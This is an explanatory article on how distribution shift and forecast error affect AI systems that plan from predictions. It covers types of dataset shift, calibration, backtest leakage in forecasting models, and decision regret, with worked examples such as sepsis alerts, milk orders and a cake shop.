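# Distribution shift and forecast error in AI systems that plan from predictions

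## What does it mean to plan from a prediction?

Many AI systems make predictions that people or other software use to plan. A supermarket's software predicts how much milk customers will buy next week, and the chain orders milk accordingly. A hospital's software estimates which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and nurses check on those patients early. Developers train such a system on many old cases with known outcomes, and the model learns patterns that connect the circumstances to the outcomes. The quality of its predictions therefore depends on how closely new cases resemble the old ones. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. The difference can be in the inputs, the outcomes, or the relation between them. A *forecast error* is the difference between what a model predicted and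 what happened. Forecast errors cause harm when someone acts on the prediction.

### Forecasts, targets, decisions and plans

People in business sometimes say they need to "hit the forecast". *Why does forecasting fail?*, a chapter in a textbook on demand forecasting, treats the phrase as a sign that they have confused a forecast with a target. A *forecast* is an honest estimate of what is likely, given everything known when the forecaster makes it. A *target* is what somebody wants to happen. Both differ from a *decision*, which is what somebody chooses to do. In the chapter's example, a healthcare provider forecasts that it will give 60,000 doses next month and decides to keep 70,000 in cold storage so that it doesn't turn anyone away. The 70,000 is a decision, so it would be a mistake to score it as a forecast that was 10,000 too high.

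A *plan* is a sequence of decisions. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals* describes planning as a response to forecasts and goals, in which the planner looks for actions that would bring the forecasts into line with the goals. The provider's plan might be to order doses today, hire vaccinators in two weeks and move stock between clinics in the third week. Planning is harder than making a single decision because information arrives along the way. In *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Büyüktahtakın (2026) describes a pattern of deciding, observing and deciding again until some final date, where each decision may depend only on what the planner has observed by then. The programmer has to enforce this condition, because a computer searching over possible futures will otherwise base its decisions on which future came true.

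Keeping the four separate is useful when something goes wrong. If the provider ends up giving 68,000 doses, the forecast was off by 8,000 but the decision was fine. Sometimes the forecast hardly matters. *Why does forecasting fail?* mentions firms whose suppliers impose such a large minimum order that the firms buy the same amount whatever the forecast, so a more accurate model would change nothing.

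### From old records to an action

Take the sepsis alert and follow it through. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, lay out the stages for systems of this kind. The developers start with past patients. For each they have inputs X, such as medical history and entries in the electronic health record, and an outcome Y, whether the patient developed sepsis. From these they fit a function

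R(X) = E[Y | X],

the expected outcome given the inputs, which for a yes-or-no outcome is simply a probability. Even at this stage the records may have holes in them. In the courts, for example, a judge who detained a defendant also made it impossible to learn whether that defendant would have turned up for trial.

Next come the live inputs. Zhu, in *The Logic of Time and Decision*, writes a forecast made at time t for a moment h steps later as

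ŷ(t+h) = f(I(t)),

where I(t) is the information available now. The notation is modest, but it shows two separate places where trouble can enter. The function f comes from the past and may be out of date; the information I(t) comes from the present and may be wrong or incomplete. For a hospital, I(t) is a set of recent entries in a patient's record. For a weather service, assembling it is a large calculation in its own right. As ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts blends readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with an earlier short-range forecast, and the resulting estimate of the atmosphere's current state is where the next forecast starts. Its researchers are also trying out a system, AI-DOP, that skips this estimate and predicts directly from the observations.

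In the hospital example, the function turns the patient's data into a score of, say, 0.35. The system usually then compares the score with a threshold t. If R(X) > t, it labels the patient high-risk and pages a nurse; otherwise it sends no alert. The medical records don't determine what t should be. A low threshold means more false alarms and a high one more missed patients, so whoever sets it has to judge which mistake is worse. The nurse then decides what to do, which is the first step that directly affects the patient.

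As Raji and colleagues insist, a score affects outcomes only through the label, the decision and the rules the organisation sets for both. Those rules vary a good deal. For example, a Kentucky law requires judges to follow the recommendation of a pretrial risk score or record a reason for departing from it. A judge with no such duty could decide differently when shown the same score from the same model.

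### Who or what acts on the forecast

In some systems no person stands between the forecast and the action. The supermarket's milk order can work this way: a model predicts demand, a second program computes the cheapest order that would meet it, and the order goes out. Operations researchers call this *predict-then-optimise*, and Büyüktahtakın describes it as still the dominant approach in many applications. In symbols,

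ξ̂ = f(s), then x* = the x in 𝒳 that minimises c(x, ξ̂).

Here s is the information the system has (the day of the week, the price, the weather), ξ̂ is the predicted demand, 𝒳 is the set of orders that fit in the lorry and on the shelf, and c is the cost. The optimiser, the program that does the second step, uses ξ̂ as if it were the true demand. It makes no allowance for error in the prediction unless someone builds one in.

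Perhaps more often, the forecast goes to a person as advice. Somebody reads that there is a 60% chance of rain and decides whether to take an umbrella. The nurse with the pager also gets a forecast as advice, as does a loan officer with an estimate of the chance of default or a college adviser with a list of students likely to drop out. A person can bring in facts the model lacks, but can also ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

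The umbrella has a small literature of its own. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, set it beside a rain dance. Both choices seem to call for a study of rain, but different studies. If Y is the outcome (rain), X₀ the action, and π the payoff, then the effect of the action on the payoff splits in two:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀).

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is what the action is worth at a given level of rain. An umbrella is worth a lot in a downpour and nothing in sunshine, so knowing this term requires predicting the rain. The term ∂Y/∂X₀ is how much the action changes the rain, which is zero for an umbrella. The value of a rain dance depends entirely on this second term, which even a perfectly accurate forecast of rain can't measure.

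Their real example of an umbrella problem is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little for a patient who dies within the year. They used insurance claims from before the surgery to predict which older Americans would die between one and twelve months after it. In a simulation, they reassigned operations from the riskiest tenth of patients to eligible patients at middling risk, which averted 10,512 futile operations and redirected $158 million a year. It also postponed surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have lived, or between three and four for every futile operation averted. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which the prediction doesn't measure.

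Many decisions that seem to need only a prediction also depend on what effect the action would have. US homelessness services widely adopted a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which Raji and colleagues describe as a measure of how likely someone is to return to homelessness within two years without extra housing support. Ranking people by that risk puts the worst-off first. Ranking them by how much the support would improve their chances can produce a different order, because the person at greatest risk may not be the one this kind of help would benefit most. People with different values disagree about which ranking to use, and Raji and colleagues complain that organisations often settle the question by accident when they adopt a tool that somebody else designed.

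An *AI agent*, a program that chooses and carries out actions by itself, can face the rain-dance question at every step. Imagine a robot vacuum cleaner with a third of its battery left. It could finish the kitchen, start on the hall or go back to its dock. For each option its software predicts the charge remaining and the floor cleaned, and it picks the option with the best predicted result. The program that does the picking is the *planner*, and the learned model that supplies the predictions is often called a *world model*. In the standard mathematical form, which Büyüktahtakın reviews, the prediction is P(s′ | s, a), the probability of landing in situation s′ after taking action a in situation s. The planner picks the action that minimises

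c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

that is, the cost now plus the expected cost still to come, V(s′), with a factor γ that can discount later costs.

The robot needs more from its data than the shop does. Customers will want roughly the same amount of milk however much the shop orders, so every past week is evidence about demand. The robot needs to know what would follow from each of several actions, but its records contain only what followed from the actions it took. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference: in any one case, we see only the outcome of the choice somebody made and have to estimate the outcomes of the alternatives. An agent's predictions are therefore weakest for actions it has rarely taken.

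### One number or a whole distribution

"60,000 doses" is a *point forecast*, a single value. A *probabilistic forecast* gives probabilities for the possible outcomes. The difference can look like a matter of politeness, a bit of hedging added to a number, but it changes what one should do. Suppose that each person the clinic turns away costs four times as much as each dose left over, and compare two forecasts with the same mean:

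- Exactly 60,000 doses needed, for certain: the best stock is 60,000.
- Either 50,000 or 70,000 needed, with equal chances: the best stock is 70,000.

In the uncertain case, a leftover dose costs one unit and a missing dose costs four. A stock of 60,000 leaves 10,000 doses over half the time and falls 10,000 short the other half, for an average cost of (10,000 + 40,000)/2 = 25,000. A stock of 70,000 never falls short and leaves 20,000 over half the time, for an average of 10,000. If the two costs were swapped, the best stock would be 50,000. Mean demand is 60,000 throughout, so the mean alone is not enough to determine the best stock.

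*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the general rule that the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss over the whole predicted distribution, where the *loss* measures how bad an action is for a given outcome. If the loss grows with the square of the error, the best action is the mean, and if it grows in proportion to the size of the error, it is the median. If a unit of shortfall and a unit of surplus carry different losses, it is a *quantile*, the value that the outcome has a stated probability of not exceeding. For the clinic, a unit of shortfall is four times as bad as a unit of surplus, so its best action is the 80% quantile, since 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

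A request for "your best forecast" is therefore ambiguous. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price by three imaginary forecasters. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and forecast the true mean each day. An "optimist" always answered 5 and a "pessimist" always answered 0.05. The statistician won easily on squared error. The pessimist won narrowly on average absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and by a wide margin on percentage error. The optimist won on a fourth common measure, which divides the error by the forecast. The statistician forecast the mean correctly, but the other three measures reward forecasts of different features of the distribution. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters beforehand either how they will be scored or which feature to forecast.

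Probabilities are also hard to check, since one rainy day does not refute a 30% chance of rain. The usual test is *calibration*, which means that it rains on about 30% of the occasions when the forecaster says 30%. Anyone who weighs costs by probabilities, as the clinic did above, needs forecasts that pass this test, but passing it is not enough. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated a similar case with 10,000 draws. A forecaster who ignored the current weather and issued the same broad distribution every time passed a standard calibration check as well as an ideal forecaster who used all the available information.

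They therefore also ask for *sharpness*, meaning that the forecast concentrates its probability on a narrow range. Their rule is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Weather researchers follow this rule. For example, *Radar Maxima* (2025) reports forecasts of heavy rain that are consistently sharper than the raw output of the weather model they start from. The comparison is imperfect, though, because one system forecasts rain at a point and the other forecasts near-peak rain over an area.

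Gneiting and colleagues also distinguish sharpness, which is a property of the forecasts alone, from calibration, which is a joint property of the forecasts and the events. An unchanged model can therefore lose its calibration when conditions change, and its forecasts will look as confident as they did before.

### Where such systems are in use

Weather forecasting is the most advanced publicly visible use of AI prediction. ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* describes machine learning as an increasingly important part of operational forecasting, alongside older physics-based models, and reports a joint project with 17 national weather services. In the United States, hurricane forecasters have used AI models operationally since June 2025 but still make the final decisions, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans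 still call the shots* (2026). Semafor's *AI weather startup outperforms official forecasts* reports that the growth of renewable power has made weather predictions more important to energy projections and trading.

Forecasts about individual people are common in hospitals, schools and courts. Raji and colleagues note their "increasing ubiquity" but describe the evidence that they improve social outcomes as slim or inconsistent. Research on automatic optimisers and agents is easier to find than routine use of them. Büyüktahtakın's survey covers applications including inventory, power grids, epidemic control, irrigation and drone delivery, but much of it concerns methods that have shown promise or that researchers are now exploring. Büyüktahtakın warns that researchers still frequently test such methods on limited or highly synthetic data.

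## Why do forecasts get worse when conditions change?

Forecasts go wrong even when nothing has changed, so it helps to take one bad forecast apart. Suppose the supermarket's software predicts that customers will buy 900 litres of milk on Saturday, and they buy 1,060. Write Y for the actual sales, x for the true inputs that day and x̃ for the inputs that reached the software. Let f be the true average demand for given inputs in the years that supplied the training data, g the true average demand now, and f̂ the function the software learned. The error of 160 litres is then a sum of four parts:

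Y − f̂(x̃) = [Y − g(x)] + [g(x) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] + [f̂(x) − f̂(x̃)].

With some invented numbers, the parts might be these:

- Noise, 20 litres. Saturdays like this one now average 1,040 litres, and this one happened to come out higher.
- Shift, 60 litres. In the training years such Saturdays averaged 980 litres, but a rival shop has since closed.
- Learning error, 30 litres. The developers had few Saturdays to learn from, or chose too simple a formula, so the software's function gives 950 where the old average was 980.
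- Input error, 50 litres. The sales feed broke on Thursday, and with stale figures the same function gives 900.

Statisticians call the noise irreducible because no forecast made from the same inputs can remove it. Adding the local football fixtures as an input would make some of it predictable. More data or a better formula reduces the learning error, and fixing the feed removes the input error, but neither reduces the 60 litres of error from the closed shop. The manager sees only the total error of 160 litres, and on another day the parts could have opposite signs and cancel out.

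Shift can also increase forecast error when the relation between inputs and demand stays the same. If the software forecasts demand poorly on hot days and a summer has more of them, its average error rises, even though each kind of day is as predictable as before.

### Three kinds of shift

The probability of seeing inputs x together with outcome y splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y).

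For the sepsis alert, p(x) describes which patients the hospital has, and p(y | x) is the chance of sepsis for a patient with given readings. In the other factorization, p(y) is how common sepsis is, and p(x | y) describes the records of patients with or without it. Distribution shift means that p(x, y) differs between training and use, and its main kinds differ in which factor changes.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | A possible cause |
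|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y∣x) | The hospital opens a ward for the elderly, so the software scores many more patients over 80. |
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x∣y) | A bad flu winter makes sepsis more common, but the records of septic patients look as they always did. |
| Concept shift | p(y∣x) | p(x), in the strict definition | Doctors start giving antibiotics to everyone with a fever, so the same readings lead to sepsis less often. |

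Researchers don't always use these names consistently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected the definitions then in use and found one paper that defined covariate shift as a change in p(y | x), which the usual definition keeps fixed. Their own definitions also depend on whether the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs. In card fraud, the customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so covariate shift can occur. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so label shift can occur. The direction of cause can also suggest what will stay the same when conditions change, since a disease usually produces much the same symptoms whether it is rare or common.

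Real events don't always fit one type of shift. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift, since a lender starts to see more applicants with high incomes. This example holds if people on a given salary are as likely to repay as before. If prices have risen too, the same salary buys less and people earning it may default more often, which is concept shift. The lender can't tell the two apart from income data alone and has to wait to see who repays.

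A recession changes both who applies for a loan, p(x), and how likely each applicant is to repay it, p(y | x). Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases where both change together because they considered them rarer and thought nobody could solve them, but the claim about rarity is hard to accept. People may also change their behaviour because of the forecast itself.

### An alarm that gets worse without changing

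A sepsis alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% goes off for 80% of patients who have sepsis and stays silent for 90% of those who don't. When 10% of patients have sepsis, the alert goes off for 170 of every 1,000 patients, and 80 of those 170 have sepsis. If the rate of sepsis falls to 2% while sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the alert goes off for 114 of every 1,000 patients, and only 16 of those 114 have sepsis.

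| | Sepsis rate 10% | Sepsis rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 80/170, about 47% | 16/114, about 14% |

Nearly half of the sepsis alarms nurses responded to used to be correct, but now only one in seven is, even though the software hasn't changed. The number of correct alarms has fallen by four fifths, while false alarms have increased because there are more patients without sepsis.

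Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds. An alarm is eight times as likely for a patient with sepsis as for one without (0.8/0.1), so it multiplies the odds of sepsis by eight. Odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9, a probability of 47%, and odds of 1 to 49 become 8 to 49, or 14%. The factor of eight doesn't change under label shift because it depends only on p(x | y). Overall accuracy rises slightly, from 89% to 89.8%, because the alert is right more often for healthy patients than for septic ones and healthy patients are now a larger share of the total, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy would record an improvement.

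Label shift is the easiest kind to repair, because a single number, the new base rate, is enough to correct the scores. Raschka's *Machine Learning Q and AI* describes a spam filter trained on equal amounts of spam and ordinary mail, when only 10% of real messages are spam. Before reading a message, the odds that it is spam are 1 to 1 in the training mix and 1 to 9 in the inbox, so dividing the odds in every score by nine corrects the scores. If the filter was well calibrated on its training mix and gives a message a 90% chance of being spam, the correction changes the odds from 9 to 1 to even, which is a 50% chance.

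All of this assumes that septic patients still look the same in the records. If sepsis became rarer because doctors now treat the worst infections early, the remaining cases could be milder and harder to spot. Sensitivity would then also fall below 80%, and correcting the base rate would not restore it.

### Reweighting the old data

Under covariate shift, the old records still show what happens to each kind of patient, but they contain the kinds in the wrong proportions. A developer can therefore give more weight to the kinds that will be more common in use. For a model h with loss ℓ, the method rests on the identity

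E_target[ℓ(h(x), y)] = E_train[w(x) ℓ(h(x), y)], where w(x) = p_target(x)/p_train(x).

The average loss in the new setting weights each pair (x, y) by p_target(x) p(y | x). Multiplying and dividing by p_train(x) gives w(x) p_train(x) p(y | x), which is the training distribution weighted by w(x) = p_target(x) / p_train(x).

For example, suppose 20% of the training patients were over 65, compared with 40% at a new hospital. Older patients get a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2 and younger ones 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If the model is wrong about 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones, its error on the training mix is 14%. The weighted error is 0.2 × 2 × 30% + 0.8 × 0.75 × 10% = 18%, which is what the new hospital should expect. Developers can also train a new model with these weights. They need only the inputs from the new hospital, not the outcomes, which often arrive much later.

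This kind of correction works only if two conditions hold. Every input in the new setting must have been possible in training, since otherwise there is no old record to reweight. The rule connecting inputs to outcomes must also be the same in both settings, a condition Mohri sets out in *Advanced Machine Learning*.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example that violates the condition on inputs. A hypothetical classifier is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then applied to cartoons. If the training set contains no cartoons, p_train(x) is zero for all of them, so calculating w(x) requires dividing by zero. Any output the classifier gives for a cartoon is extrapolation. Moreno-Torres and colleagues point out that lenders create similar gaps in their own data, because applicants rejected under the old model never get the chance to repay.

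Having very few relevant training records is almost as bad as having none. If half of the new population resembles only five of 10,000 training records, each of those five gets a weight of 0.5/0.0005 = 1,000. The weighted estimate is still correct on average, but the estimate for half the population depends on five records.

Reweighting old records can't correct for concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, because a weight changes how much a record counts, not the outcome it contains. Once a hospital gives antibiotics to everyone with a fever, its old records of feverish patients show what happened without that policy, and giving them more weight makes the model fit outdated outcomes more closely. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of dataset shift for this reason. Its cause lies outside the training data, and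 no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

### A limit on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a yes-or-no prediction can get. Let S be the source domain, where the training data come from, and T the target domain, where people use the model. Let H be the set of rules that the learning method can choose from, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) the share of cases that a rule h gets wrong in each domain. Then, for every h in H,

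ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

The error in the new domain is at most the error in the old one, plus a measure of how much the inputs differ between the two, plus the combined error of the best single rule for both domains.

The measure of movement, d_HΔH, comes from disagreements. Take any two rules in H and find how often they disagree in each domain. The largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of rules, is ½ d_HΔH. If the patients at a new hospital have different surnames but no rule in H uses surnames, the measure ignores the difference. The last term is

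λ = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)].

In the target domain, h can be wrong only where the best joint rule, h*, is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½ d_HΔH higher in the target than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and the movement term gives the bound. If the source error is 5%, the movement term is 10 points and λ is 2%, the error in the target domain is at most 17%.

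Developers can approximate the movement term without outcomes from the new domain by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better the classifier does, the further the inputs have moved. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable for most sets of rules, so in practice people settle for a good one.

λ is the real difficulty. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), estimating it usually takes at least some cases from the new domain with known outcomes. Imagine an extreme concept shift in which every yes becomes a no while the inputs stay the same. A rule that was perfect before is now always wrong. The source error is zero and so is the movement term, so a developer who measured only those two would expect no errors at all. Every rule's two error rates now add up to 100%, which makes λ equal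 to one, and the bound says correctly and uselessly that the error is at most 100%.

Even when λ is small, the bound gives the worst-case error, and the actual error may be lower. A model applied to a population of easier cases may do better than before.

Later theorists have extended the result beyond yes-or-no predictions. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) also identifies a flaw in the usual measure of concept shift, which compares the old and new values of p(y | x). The measure isn't well defined where the new inputs don't overlap with the old ones, because there is no old value to compare. The paper proposes a replacement and a way to estimate it from finite samples.

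### Why backtests flatter a model

Before putting a model to use, developers normally run a *backtest*, which tests it on past data as if the outcomes were not yet known. If they shuffle ten years of daily sales, train on a random nine tenths and test on the rest, the training and test days come from the same distribution, so the shuffle removes the shift that the test should measure. The model can also estimate a Tuesday's sales from those of the Monday and Wednesday around it, but in a real forecast Wednesday's sales would not be known yet. Forecasters therefore split the data by date, training on earlier days and testing on later ones. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, describe repeated tests that roll forward through time as the accepted best practice for models trained on a single series.

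Splitting data by date doesn't prevent all *leakage*, the use of information that would not have been available when the forecast was due. A sepsis model might use antibiotic orders as an input, including some that doctors entered after making the diagnosis. Past data can also change later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) notes that the energy company Enron drastically restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer hold the original figures. A backtest for 2001 on such a database uses figures that investors didn't have at the time.

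Language models that forecast events often use a search engine restricted to pages from before a given date. A search for "jan 6" with a 2020 cutoff returned results about US politics, although the date became strongly linked to politics only with the events of January 2021. One result had the wrong date. Another, on how the Electoral College works, was relevant only because of what happened later.

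The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a fair question in 2021. But if it appears in a test set built in 2025 from questions with known answers, the answer has to be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, could be deduced this way.

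Pretrained models make the problem worse because their training data may already contain the outcomes they are asked to forecast. *Time-series foundation models* learn from huge collections of series, such as electricity use and share prices, and then forecast new series without further training. Meyer and colleagues checked 401 datasets against 22 of these models and found that 94% had been used to train at least one of them.

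Keeping the test series out of the training data isn't enough for a clean test either, because related series from the test period can still improve the forecasts. In one experiment, a model forecast passenger numbers on the Madrid metro without having trained on them. Its average error was 439 when its training data for buses, roads and trains stopped before the test period, and 248 when those data ran through the test period. Another experiment used the stock market crash of early 2020. Small models forecast the American S&P 500 after training on seven other major share indices and hundreds of unrelated series. Up to the start of May, the average error was 217 for models whose share data ended in 2019 and 190 for models whose data ran through 2020. After that, the two groups did equally well. The effect was modest, and it went the other way in two of ten runs, but it appeared during the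 crash, when a clean test would have been most informative.

To check whether a language model's forecasting scores are inflated by leakage, meaning that it saw the answers in training, researchers usually compare its scores on questions resolved before and after its *training cut-off*, the date when its training data end. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions resolved at least 30 days after each model's cut-off, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four still did significantly better on the older questions. They attribute this to models legitimately having better information about times close to their cut-off, which produces the same pattern as leakage.

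To measure the effect of leakage, they further trained two copies of a model on text that included news-style documents about forecasting questions. The training differed only in that one copy's documents stated the outcomes and the other's had them removed. They scored the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). On questions with no added documents, the two copies' scores differed by at most 0.003. On questions with 64 documents each, the copy trained on the outcomes scored 0.063 better.

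If leaked information moves a forecast P a fraction w of the way to the outcome Y, the error becomes (1 − w)(P − Y) and the squared error is multiplied by (1 − w)², so moving halfway removes three quarters of the squared error. The gain also depends on how wrong the forecast would have been without the leak. At 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the 20% of questions that the clean copy had forecast best and 0.128 on the 20% it had forecast worst. A leaky backtest therefore overstates a model's accuracy most on surprising events, where a planner most needs to know how the model will do.

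There is less evidence of leakage in commercial models. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's answers to past questions with forecasts that related models had made in real time. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger just before its cut-off than just after, with a confidence interval from 0.057 to 0.124. When they compared it with other companies' models, the jump was 0.034 and not statistically significant. They found no significant leakage in the other current models they tested, though the tests could have missed small amounts. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that the flaws they found inflated published results.

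For finance, *The New Quant* (2025) recommends tests that roll forward in time, with strict publication cut-offs for the training text and stress tests across market conditions. Meyer and colleagues want every test observation to be later than the newest training data of any model in the comparison. For a newly released model, that means waiting for new events. A few months of events can provide test data that wasn't in the training data, but the score applies only to the conditions in those months.

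## How does a wrong forecast become a costly decision?

A backtest measures how far a model's forecasts were from the outcomes, but not how much the errors harmed the people who acted on the forecasts. A model with smaller errors can still lead to worse decisions.

In predict-then-optimise, the arrangement behind the supermarket's automatic milk order, the optimiser picks the action that would be best if the model's estimate were true. *Regret* measures what a wrong estimate costs. Write ξ for the true quantity, ξ̂ for the estimate, c(x, ξ) for the cost of action x, and x*(ξ̂) for the action the optimiser picks. Then

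regret = c(x*(ξ̂), ξ) − min over x of c(x, ξ).

This compares the decision with what someone would have done with hindsight, which is a harsh standard when the outcome is partly random. A shop with a perfect demand forecast will still have leftovers on some days and empty shelves on others. A fairer benchmark is the best decision available to someone who knows the true probabilities but not the outcome. The *expected regret* is then

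E[c(x*(ξ̂), ξ)] − min over x of E[c(x, ξ)],

with both averages taken over the true distribution of ξ. It is zero whenever the forecast leads to the best available decision, however the day turns out.

### A shop that orders too many cakes, or too few

Suppose a shop buys cakes for 4 each, sells them for 10 and throws away whatever is left. Its model forecasts that demand D is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If the shop has already ordered Q cakes, one more costs 4 for certain and brings in 10 if demand exceeds Q. The extra cake is worth buying as long as

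10 × P(D > Q) > 4,

so the shop should stop when the chance of selling another cake has fallen to 40%. That is the 60% quantile of demand. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, derives the general rule for this *newsvendor problem*: with unit cost c and price p, order the (p − c)/p quantile. The clinic's 80% quantile came from the same reasoning. In a normal distribution the 60% quantile lies 0.253 standard deviations above the mean, so the shop orders 100 + 0.253 × 20, or about 105 cakes.

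If the model had passed on only its mean, the optimiser would have ordered 100, and expected profit would have been about 2.5 lower even though the forecast was correct. Liu explains that the mean is enough when the cost is proportional to the unknown quantity. This is true of travel times along a route but not of a cake order.

Now let demand shift, so that its true mean is 70 or 130 while the standard deviation stays at 20. The shop doesn't know and still orders 105. For a true mean μ, standard deviation σ and z = (Q − μ)/σ, its expected profit is

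6μ − σ[4z + 10 L(z)], where L(z) = φ(z) − z[1 − Φ(z)].

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, and σL(z) is the expected number of customers who find no cake.

| True mean demand | Best order | Expected profit from the best order | Expected profit from ordering 105 | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 75 | 343 | 277 | 66 |
| 100 | 105 | 523 | 523 | 0 |
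| 130 | 135 | 703 | 620 | 83 |

The forecast mean is wrong by 30 cakes in both the top and bottom rows, but forecasting too low costs a quarter more than forecasting too high, because a missed sale loses a profit of 6 while an unsold cake wastes only 4. Accuracy measures that treat the two errors alike, such as average squared error, don't reflect this difference. As a share of the profit the shop could have made, however, the loss is larger when demand falls (19%) than when it rises (12%). A small business with rent to pay may reasonably worry more about falling demand.

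In this example, the size of the forecast error matters more than its direction. If the forecast mean is wrong by 10 cakes, the expected regret is 9 or 10, so an error three times as large causes seven or eight times as much regret. Near the best order, the last few cakes are almost as likely to make money as to lose it, so ordering slightly too many or too few makes little difference.

### Errors that cost nothing

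For the cake shop, any error in the quantile changes the size of the order a little. But many decisions are choices between separate options, where an error does harm only if it changes which option looks best.

Suppose a driver can choose between a road that will take 30 minutes and one that will take 40. One model predicts 10 and 60 minutes. It is wrong by 20 minutes on each road, but the driver still chooses the faster one, so the regret, or time lost compared with the best choice, is zero. A second model predicts 36 and 35 minutes. It is wrong by only 6 and 5 minutes, but a driver who relies on it chooses the slower road, and the regret is 10 minutes. Anyone choosing between the models by average error would pick the second.

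There is a limit on how bad this can get. Call the true times A and B and the predictions Â and B̂, and suppose the driver takes road A because Â ≤ B̂. If B was really faster, the regret is

A − B = (A − Â) + (Â − B̂) + (B̂ − B).

The middle term is zero or negative, so the regret can't exceed the sum of the two errors. With the second model's predictions (and the roads' names swapped), that limit is 11 minutes and the regret is 10. In Liu's more general version, the limit is the size of the prediction error multiplied by the size of the change in the decision. If a delivery firm sends 1,000 vans down the wrong road and each loses ten minutes, the firm loses about a week of driving time.

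The limit does not hold when the uncertain quantity determines whether a plan is possible. Suppose software predicts that an electric van can travel 102 kilometres on its remaining charge, and the planner gives it a 100-kilometre route. If the true range is 98, an error of 4 kilometres leaves the van stranded. If the software had predicted 150 and the true range was 130, the error would have been five times as large, but the van would still have completed the route. Liu points out that in such problems a plan that works for the average value can fail in many individual cases, so the planner needs to know more than the average.

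### Training a model on its decisions

More accurate predictions may not lead to better decisions, so developers could instead train the model to produce good decisions, an approach called *decision-focused learning*. Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its prediction error on past cases, usually the squared error. Decision-focused training works out what action the optimiser would have taken in each past case given the model's prediction, then adjusts the model to reduce the loss from that action.

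The best-known version comes from Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*. Let t be the list of true travel times for every stretch of road, t̂ the predicted times, and w(t̂) the route that would be fastest if the predictions were true, written as a list of ones and zeros for the stretches it uses and skips. The *SPO loss* is

ℓ(t̂, t) = t·w(t̂) − t·w(t),

the true time on the chosen route minus the true time on the fastest one. This is the hindsight regret from the start of the section, applied to a problem with linear costs.

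"Smart 'Predict, then Optimize'" illustrates the SPO loss with two roads and 20 past cases. Each road's cost is a curved function of a single input, but the model can only fit straight lines, so it can't match the costs everywhere. Ordinary fitting produces lines that follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the driver takes the wrong road for a range of inputs. Fitting on the SPO loss produces lines that look nothing like the data but cross where the curves do, so the errors don't change the choice of road in any of the 20 cases, and every decision is right.

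The SPO loss is hard to train on. Developers usually train a model by changing its settings slightly and keeping the changes that reduce the loss. But a slight change in predicted times usually leaves the route as it was, so the loss stays exactly the same and gives no hint of which way to go. Then at some point the route switches and the loss jumps. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a substitute, *SPO+*, which is never lower than the SPO loss and changes gradually. For two roads it has a simple form. If the faster road is truly faster by g minutes and the model predicts that it is faster by ĝ minutes, then

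SPO+ = max(0, g − 2ĝ).

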